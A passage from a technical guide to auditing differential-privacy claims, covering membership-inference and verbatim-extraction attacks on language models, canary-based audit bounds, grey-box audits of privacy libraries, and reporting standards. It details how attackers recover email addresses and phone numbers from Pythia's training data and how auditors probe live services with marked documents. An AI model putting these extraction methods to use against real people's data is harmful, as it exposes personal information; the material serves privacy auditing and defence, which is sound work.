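| ε = 2 | 64.7% | 8.8% | 2.77 |

The noise made the attack much weaker but did not stop it. A guarantee of ε = 2 limits the influence of one email, but the median sender wrote 279. Multiplying the two gives that sender an ε above 500, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The private models may also have leaked less partly because they learned less. Ordinary training reached a loss below 2.67 after a third of a pass through the data.

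The counts behind the TPR column are too small to support its apparent finding that DP made the most confident guesses more accurate. All the rates are multiples of 1/68, so the column apparently compares three identified users with six or seven. With 68 non-members, an FPR of 1% allows no false positives. Under Clopper–Pearson limits, even seven true positives and no false positives give a lower bound of zero.

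Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, use only generated text to test whether information about a person or organization was in the training data, and report an AUC of up to 0.97 for people. That information may come from other people's writing, so a successful test doesn't show that the person contributed any text. It therefore can't be evidence against a user-level guarantee, which limits only the effect of what the user contributed.

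### Private fine-tuning for whole users

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues wrote that user-level DP did not yet scale to large language models. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), Chua, Huang and colleagues tested group privacy and user-wise DP-SGD, the two methods described earlier, on text-generation tasks. User-wise DP-SGD clips the average of each user's gradients.

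An audit should give every canary user as many messages as the program accepts. In user-wise DP-SGD, putting the same secret in all of a user's messages keeps the messages' gradients aligned, so averaging them weakens the signal less.

A low bound is harder to interpret if the guarantee comes from group privacy. The formula covers the worst case, in which all of a user's messages push the model in the same direction, and real training may leak much less than that.

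Andrew and colleagues had already audited user-level training of a language model for federated word prediction, but their model was far smaller than those companies now fine-tune.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Fine-tuned models usually leak more about a given text than pretrained ones, because the dataset is smaller and the model often trains on it several times. How much they leak also depends on the fine-tuning method. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models without DP on news articles from the XSum collection, once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA.

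| Model | TPR at 1% FPR, all weights | TPR at 1% FPR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA reduced the attack's true positive rate (TPR) in every case, but by less in the larger models. LoRA does not guarantee privacy, and a stronger attack could find more leakage.

One person's text is a tiny part of pretraining data. In the analysis by Kandpal and colleagues, the average attack score for a user is at most α · χ², where α is the user's share of the training data and χ² measures how much the user's text differs from everyone else's. If χ² is 100, the limit is about 1.5 for a user who wrote one sixty-eighth of the data, but only 0.0001 for one who wrote a millionth. This helps explain why attacks on pretrained models often do little better than guessing when members and non-members come from the same distribution.

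The idealized model in that analysis has learned how people write without memorizing particular passages. Real models do memorize some passages, and average scores can hide this. Average scores can also hide unstable results for individual texts. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hayes and colleagues that the verdict on a text can change with the randomness of training. An auditor with one pretrained model can't tell how often this happens.

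### Converting a published attack result

Ilić and colleagues report that EZ reached a TPR of 14.0% at an FPR of 0.1% on GPT-2 after full fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. The direct formula gives ln(0.140/0.001) ≈ 4.9. Such a value is an audit bound only if several conditions hold.

1. Chance must decide which passages go into training.
2. The auditor must not use the membership labels to set the threshold. "TPR at 0.1% FPR" does use them, because the threshold is the score that 0.1% of the non-members exceed.
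3. The confidence limit must suit guesses about a single model. Clopper–Pearson limits for separate training runs don't apply.
4. The auditor must choose the dataset in advance or correct for the choice. The TPR at the same FPR was 9.8% on a second collection and 33.1% on a third.
5. The bound must refer to the right unit. Here it is a passage of 128 tokens, not a person.

The experiment had 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, so these rates mean about 1,400 true positives and 10 false positives. If an auditor had fixed the number of "in" guesses at 1,410 and met the other conditions, the one-run theorem would give a bound of about 4.4 at 95% confidence with δ = 0, and about 4.3 with δ = 10^−5. If the auditor instead chose the threshold on a random half of the passages, the bound from the other half would be about 4.2 with δ = 0.

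Sampling error therefore explains only a small part of the uncertainty, and the random assignment matters much more. Even a valid bound would not refute a privacy guarantee, because the model was fine-tuned without DP and no guarantee was claimed.

### Verbatim extraction

Membership tests check whether a text was in the training data, while extraction tests check whether the model will reproduce it. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, Pythia's training collection, each containing an email address or telephone number. For each one, Maricato gave the model the text just before the identifier and sampled 32 continuations.

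A model may produce a common address in any context, so Maricato repeated the test with an unrelated prefix and counted a leak only if the identifier appeared after the correct prefix but not after the unrelated one. Pythia-6.9B leaked 83 of the 500 identifiers (16.6%), and the smallest model tested, with 410 million parameters, leaked 5.6%. Pythia-6.9B's rate was 35.8% when the prefix was computer code or similar text and 12.1% when it was prose. Removing duplicate documents from the training data made no detectable difference in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

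On a related benchmark of Pile documents, average membership scores barely distinguished training documents from others. A score based on how much of a document's continuation the model recovered had an AUC of 0.57, lower than the 0.65 of a classifier that used only the documents' words, without querying the model.

These findings are compatible. Suppose an attack identifies 16.6% of the members perfectly and can't distinguish the rest from non-members. Its AUC is 0.166 + 0.834 × 0.5, or 0.583, which looks close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The TPR at a very low FPR would reveal the exposed group, but only if the test includes enough non-members to measure an FPR that low.

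Maricato attributes each leak to the particular document, but the control shows only that the identifier depends on the prefix. A model might infer a work address from a name and a company in the prefix, or learn it from other emails in the same thread. Running the test on documents not used in training would show how often this happens.

An auditor also can't convert extraction into ε without comparing included canaries with excluded ones. Mitchell and colleagues make this comparison in their reconstruction test. They give the model the first 50 tokens of each canary, let it predict the next ten, and subtract the number of excluded canaries whose endings it reconstructs from the number of included ones. An auditor who guesses "in" whenever the model reconstructs an ending gets a TPR and an FPR, as in any other audit.

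Mitchell and colleagues found that canaries generated at very high temperatures were the easiest to detect with membership tests, while those generated at moderate temperatures were the easiest to reconstruct. A model can assign a strange text a noticeably higher probability after training and still be very unlikely to write it.

Differential privacy protects against the two attacks to very different degrees. Suppose one record contains a random six-digit code, and swapping it for another code is protected with ε = 8 and δ = 0. An attacker who knows everything except the code can name it with probability at most

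e^8 / (999,999 + e^8) ≈ 0.3%.

The same ε for adding or removing a record allows an attacker to detect membership with 99.97% accuracy. A large ε can therefore still prevent an attacker from extracting an unpredictable secret. This protection weakens quickly if the secret appears in many records, as a telephone number in an email signature does.

### Auditing a live service

Outsiders usually can't control what goes into a company's training data, apart from what their own accounts contribute. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) uses such accounts to test whether a service trains on its customers' private documents through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that receive good ratings. The auditor opens accounts, uploads realistic documents that contain a hidden marker, and asks questions that make the service consult them. The auditor then rates the answers to reward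 a particular behaviour when the marker is present.

To turn this into an audit with a confidence level, the auditor can prepare a different marker for each account and toss a coin to decide whether to use that account. After the company releases a new model, the auditor shows it every marker and guesses which accounts were used. The test must run from fresh accounts that can't retrieve the original documents, because otherwise the service might look up the answer, which would reveal nothing about training.

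Certifying a large ε this way would take thousands of accounts, but testing a promise not to train on customers' documents takes far fewer. If the promise is kept, ε = 0 for those documents and each guess has a 50% chance of being right. Five correct guesses out of five would refute the promise at 95% confidence, since chance alone would produce them only 3.1% of the time. Ten out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

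## Judging and reporting an audit result

Any audit bound above zero refutes a claim that ε = 0. If the claimed ε is larger, the auditor has to compare it with the audit bound, and different people may have calculated the two numbers under different assumptions.

The comparison also depends on the purpose of the audit. Annamalai and colleagues distinguish verifying a guarantee from estimating how much a program leaks in practice. Only verification calls for the strongest canary and the most access that the guarantee covers.

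### A bound above the claimed guarantee

If the bound is higher than the claim, either the program leaks more than claimed or the audit is faulty. The auditor should first check that both numbers refer to the same guarantee. Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 for adding or removing a record, and an auditor who swaps one record for another gets a bound of 1.6. The claim allows up to 2 for a swap, so there is no contradiction. The values of δ also have to match.

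The statistics may also be wrong. Recomputing the bound with the direct formulas and a threshold fixed beforehand rules out errors from threshold selection or a wrong Gaussian assumption.

Two control experiments can expose other mistakes. In one, the auditor runs the same procedure on a program with a known ε, such as randomized response. If the 95% bounds exceed the known value in clearly more than 5% of repetitions, the procedure is flawed. In the other, the placebo run from the protocol for recommenders, the attacker should do no better than chance.

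If the bound is still too high, the auditor should train new models and repeat the test at a stricter confidence level. Otherwise, a company that audits every release at 95% confidence could report errors in correct software several times a year. The most convincing last step is to find the error in the code, fix it and see the bound fall.

### A violation from start to finish

Tramèr and colleagues took many of these precautions before reporting that the code for Backpropagation Clipping violated its guarantee of ε = 0.21. They had reason to be suspicious because, by their account, the method beat the state of the art by a factor of 30.

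To find a good canary, they mislabelled 25 MNIST test images and trained 1,000 models with each one, plus 1,000 without any. They kept the image that gave the highest bound and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained another 2,000 models only to choose the loss threshold. They then discarded all these models and trained 200,000 new ones for the bound of 2.79. The whole project took 50 hours on eight GPUs, but the 1,000 models needed to reject the claim would have taken only about eight GPU-hours.

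They then read the code and found that the program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, so each image's error signal was already divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it. After clipping, one image could shift a layer's gradient by up to 0.01. But the program divided by 4,096 again when it calculated the noise, so it added only enough to hide a shift of 0.01/4,096.

A simple check would have caught this without an attack. If one image can shift the gradient by at most s, a batch of B images cannot produce a gradient longer than B · s. The faulty program failed this check. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other private training code.

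The audit proved the violation but did not measure its size. By the Gaussian formula, ε = 0.21 at δ = 10^−5 corresponds to a μ of about 0.064. With noise 4,096 times too small, the privacy proof would guarantee only a μ of about 260, which permits practically perfect attacks.

### Looking inside the code

An audit of the final model can detect an error without showing where it is. It also needs a good attack and many samples. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a grey-box audit, which inspects a program's intermediate steps while it runs.

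A private program typically consists of a few functions that add noise, surrounded by ordinary code. The audit runs the program on a small dataset and records each noise function's inputs and outputs. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, and makes each noise function return its recorded output. The surrounding code should behave identically in both runs, because everything it is allowed to depend on is the same. The inputs to the noise functions may differ, but by no more than the program's declared sensitivity, which is the largest change one record can cause.

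Suppose a program doubles a count before adding noise but still declares a sensitivity of 1. Adding one record changes the noise function's input by 2, so two runs are enough to reveal the error. If the auditor doesn't trust a noise function, a second version of the method runs it many times on the recorded inputs and estimates its leakage statistically.

The researchers tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. The table gives five of the faults.

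| Library | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values, then computes the covariance from the original data | One extreme record can have unlimited influence |
| Diffprivlib | Uses only the lower end of a feature's range to set the noise in linear regression | A range of 0 to 100 gives a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000 |
| Synthcity | Sets the noise to zero under certain settings | The program releases the true value |
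| MOSTLY AI | Runs two private computations on some columns but counts one | The cost is 2ε, but the program reports ε |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of training records to scale the updates | The updates reveal the size of the dataset |

The total of 13 is slightly misleading. The paper's summary table marks only 12 faults, and one of them, in SmartNoise SQL, made the privacy accounting too cautious and caused no leak. But the researchers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. They found none in the parts of OpenDP, JAX Privacy and Google's library that they tested, though other datasets might reveal some.

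Unlike an audit bound above the claim, a grey-box fault shows only that the program breaks an assumption of its proof, and the resulting leak may be tiny. The Opacus fault matters under the add/remove convention, where the number of records is private. If neighbouring datasets instead differ by swapping one record, they have the same size and the code reveals nothing about the difference. Even under add/remove, the leak shrinks as the dataset grows.

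Conversely, a statistical audit can easily miss a fault like the one in MOSTLY AI. If the true ε is 2 and the developer reports 1, an audit that recovers 40% of the true ε gives a lower bound of 0.8, which does not contradict the reported value. But the grey-box method requires the source code and control over the program's random numbers, and its basic version assumes the privacy accountant is correct. A developer should use both kinds of audit, while an outsider may have access only to the model.

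### A bound close to the claim

A bound just below the claimed guarantee shows that the proof is nearly tight, so no better analysis could reduce ε much for an attacker with the same access. It also suggests that the code has no serious error, because such an error would probably have pushed the bound above the claim. A developer can check whether the audit detects errors by planting some, as in the one-run audits of DP-SGD.

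Such a result is less welcome to the people in the data. A lower bound of 7.5 against a claim of 8 shows that, for at least one possible record and attacker, the real leakage is nearly as large as the guarantee allows.

### A bound far below the claim

A low bound may reflect real protection, a weak attack or too few samples. The auditor can check for too few samples by calculating the highest bound the sample size allows. With 1,000 models per side, that limit is about 5.6, so a bound of 5 against a claim of 8 is close to the most the audit could have shown.

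To test the attack, the auditor can train the same models without noise. If the lower bound stays low, the attack is too weak to show whether the noise helps. If it rises sharply, the noise protects against this attack, though perhaps not against a better one. Stronger canaries and more access for the attacker can narrow the gap between the audit's lower bound and the proven upper bound.

A bound of zero is not evidence of privacy, because an audit can miss a real leak. Suppose an algorithm has a true ε of 0.5 and the auditor has the best possible attack, which is right 62% of the time. In a one-run audit with 50 guesses, the attack would get about 31 right. Blind guessing does at least that well 6% of the time, so the bound at 95% confidence is zero. The auditor can report only that this attack found no significant leak in 50 guesses.

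### Models trained without differential privacy

For a model trained without DP, a high lower bound is still evidence of a leak. A low one is even less reassuring than it would be for a model trained with DP, because no proof sets an upper limit on ε. If the audit gives a lower bound of 0.5 and the claimed guarantee is 8, the true ε is between 0.5 and 8, provided the proof and the code are correct. Without a guarantee, it could be any number above 0.5.

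Melis and colleagues present "empirical differential privacy", which measures leakage with attacks, as a practical safeguard that allows more useful models than adding noise. Attacks can help a developer compare two models, but they cannot replace an upper bound on leakage. The reported ε can also depend heavily on the reporting rule. In one of the paper's results, an attack on an image classifier gave a 95% interval for ε from −0.75 to 1.76. The toolkit reports the upper end, so it would give at least 1.76, while the lower end supports only a lower bound of zero.

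An auditor who has only one finished model can use ε* (Epsilon*), a metric by Negoescu and colleagues. It compares the share of training records whose loss is below a threshold with the same share of new records. If the shares are 30% and 10%, the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is 1.10. The calculation also includes the reverse ratio and the shares above the threshold, and it subtracts δ as in the direct formulas. ε* is the highest value over many thresholds.

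Because these shares describe whole groups of records, a low ε* gives little assurance to any particular person. If a model has memorized one patient's record out of 10,000, that record is a tiny part of the training group. The recommended version of the metric fits a smooth curve to all the losses, which hides the record almost completely. An audit that uses the record as its canary could reveal the memorization.

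In tests on more than 500 models, DP training lowered ε*, which was always below the ε used in training. This does not confirm the privacy guarantee, because ε* and the training ε measure different things. The metric is more useful for comparing versions of a model during development, as long as the new records come from the same population as the training data.

### How ε relates to harm

Critics object that ε measures the wrong thing. Membership is often no secret, as in a census, and people worry more about someone learning their diagnosis or address. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, address this with reconstruction advantage, which is the attacker's chance of correctly inferring someone's data if that person took part, minus the chance if a random other person took part instead.

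The subtraction matters because many secrets are easy to guess. In one experiment, an attacker predicted people's race or ethnicity from their other attributes without using the audited model. The attacker was right 81% of the time on census data and 73% of the time on Texas hospital records, but the reconstruction advantage was zero.

If a secret has m equally likely values and the attacker knows nothing else about the person's record, the advantage is at most

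(e^ε − 1 + mδ) / (e^ε + m − 1) · (m − 1)/m.

Here ε refers to swapping one record for another. The table gives the limit in percentage points for δ = 0.

| ε | 2 possible values | 10 values | 1,000 values | 1,000,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 13.2 | 0.17 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 75.8 | 5.1 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 89.7 | 74.8 | 0.30 |

When a secret has two possible values, a blind guess is right half the time, so the advantage cannot exceed 50 points. At ε = 8, a yes-or-no answer has almost no protection, unlike the random six-digit code in the earlier example. If the attacker may know any part of the record, the limit on the advantage is (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), multiplied by the chance that two random records differ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, this is at most 46 points, however many values the secret has.

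Even for the same secret, two algorithms with the same ε can carry different risks. For example, a survey question might have ten equally likely answers, with each person randomizing their own answer at ε = 8. Under randomized response, which usually reports the true answer, the attacker's advantage can reach 89.7 points. Optimal unary encoding instead sends ten yes-or-no bits and reports the bit for the true answer as "yes" only half the time, which limits the advantage to 44.9 points.

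The critics are therefore right that ε alone doesn't measure harm, though it does limit the harm from taking part. Neither ε nor reconstruction advantage accounts for harm from general statistics. If a study finds that smokers are more likely to get cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker was in the study.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also convert measured advantages back into ε, but their figures are averages of five estimates without a confidence guarantee, so they are not audit bounds. The figures were closer to the true ε than those of an earlier tool, which could not report more than about 12.25. That tool used Clopper–Pearson limits, and 12.25 is close to the highest value those limits allow with its one million runs.

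### Official guidance

In March 2025 NIST replaced its December 2023 draft with final guidelines for evaluating DP claims. They are meant to help organizations assess claims such as a vendor's promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. The guidelines arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe "privacy hazards", common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice.

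A separate NIST article on software bugs highlights two errors: adding the wrong amount of noise and miscalculating the sensitivity. The library audit found both. The article also lists flawed proofs, rounding in computer arithmetic, poor random-number generators and a program's running time. An attacker who sees only the finished model would not detect a leak through running time, so a membership audit can't replace a review of the whole system.

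Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. Melis and colleagues cite it as a reason to measure leakage, but Article 35 doesn't prescribe a value of ε or a particular attack.

### What to report

Published audits often leave out details that a reader needs. Annamalai and colleagues found that several important papers do not state which neighbouring convention they use. Others report an (ε, δ) result that depends on a Gaussian trade-off curve, and some give no confidence interval at all. Annamalai and colleagues propose including a standard "auditing card" with each audit. The table lists what such a card should contain, with the Backpropagation Clipping audit as an example.

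| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed guarantee | ε, δ and what the guarantee covers | ε = 0.21 at δ = 10^−5 for the trained model |
| Unit | A record, a passage of text or a whole user | One image |
| Neighbouring relation | Add/remove, swap or replacement with a blank | Add/remove |
| Access | Every update, the final weights or only answers | The final model's loss on the canary |
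| Canaries | How many, what kind and how the auditor chose them | One mislabelled image, the best of 25 in trial runs |
| Randomization | What chance decided, and the number of runs or guesses | 100,000 independent runs with the canary and 100,000 without |
| Threshold rule | When and on which data the auditor chose it | A loss of 2.64, chosen on 2,000 separate models |
| Conversion | The formula and any assumption about the noise | Direct formula, no assumption |
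| Confidence | The level and the type of interval | 1 − 10^−10, Clopper–Pearson |
| Ceiling | The highest bound a perfect attack could have reached | About 8.3 |
| Result | The audit bound, with the raw counts | 2.79, from 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives |
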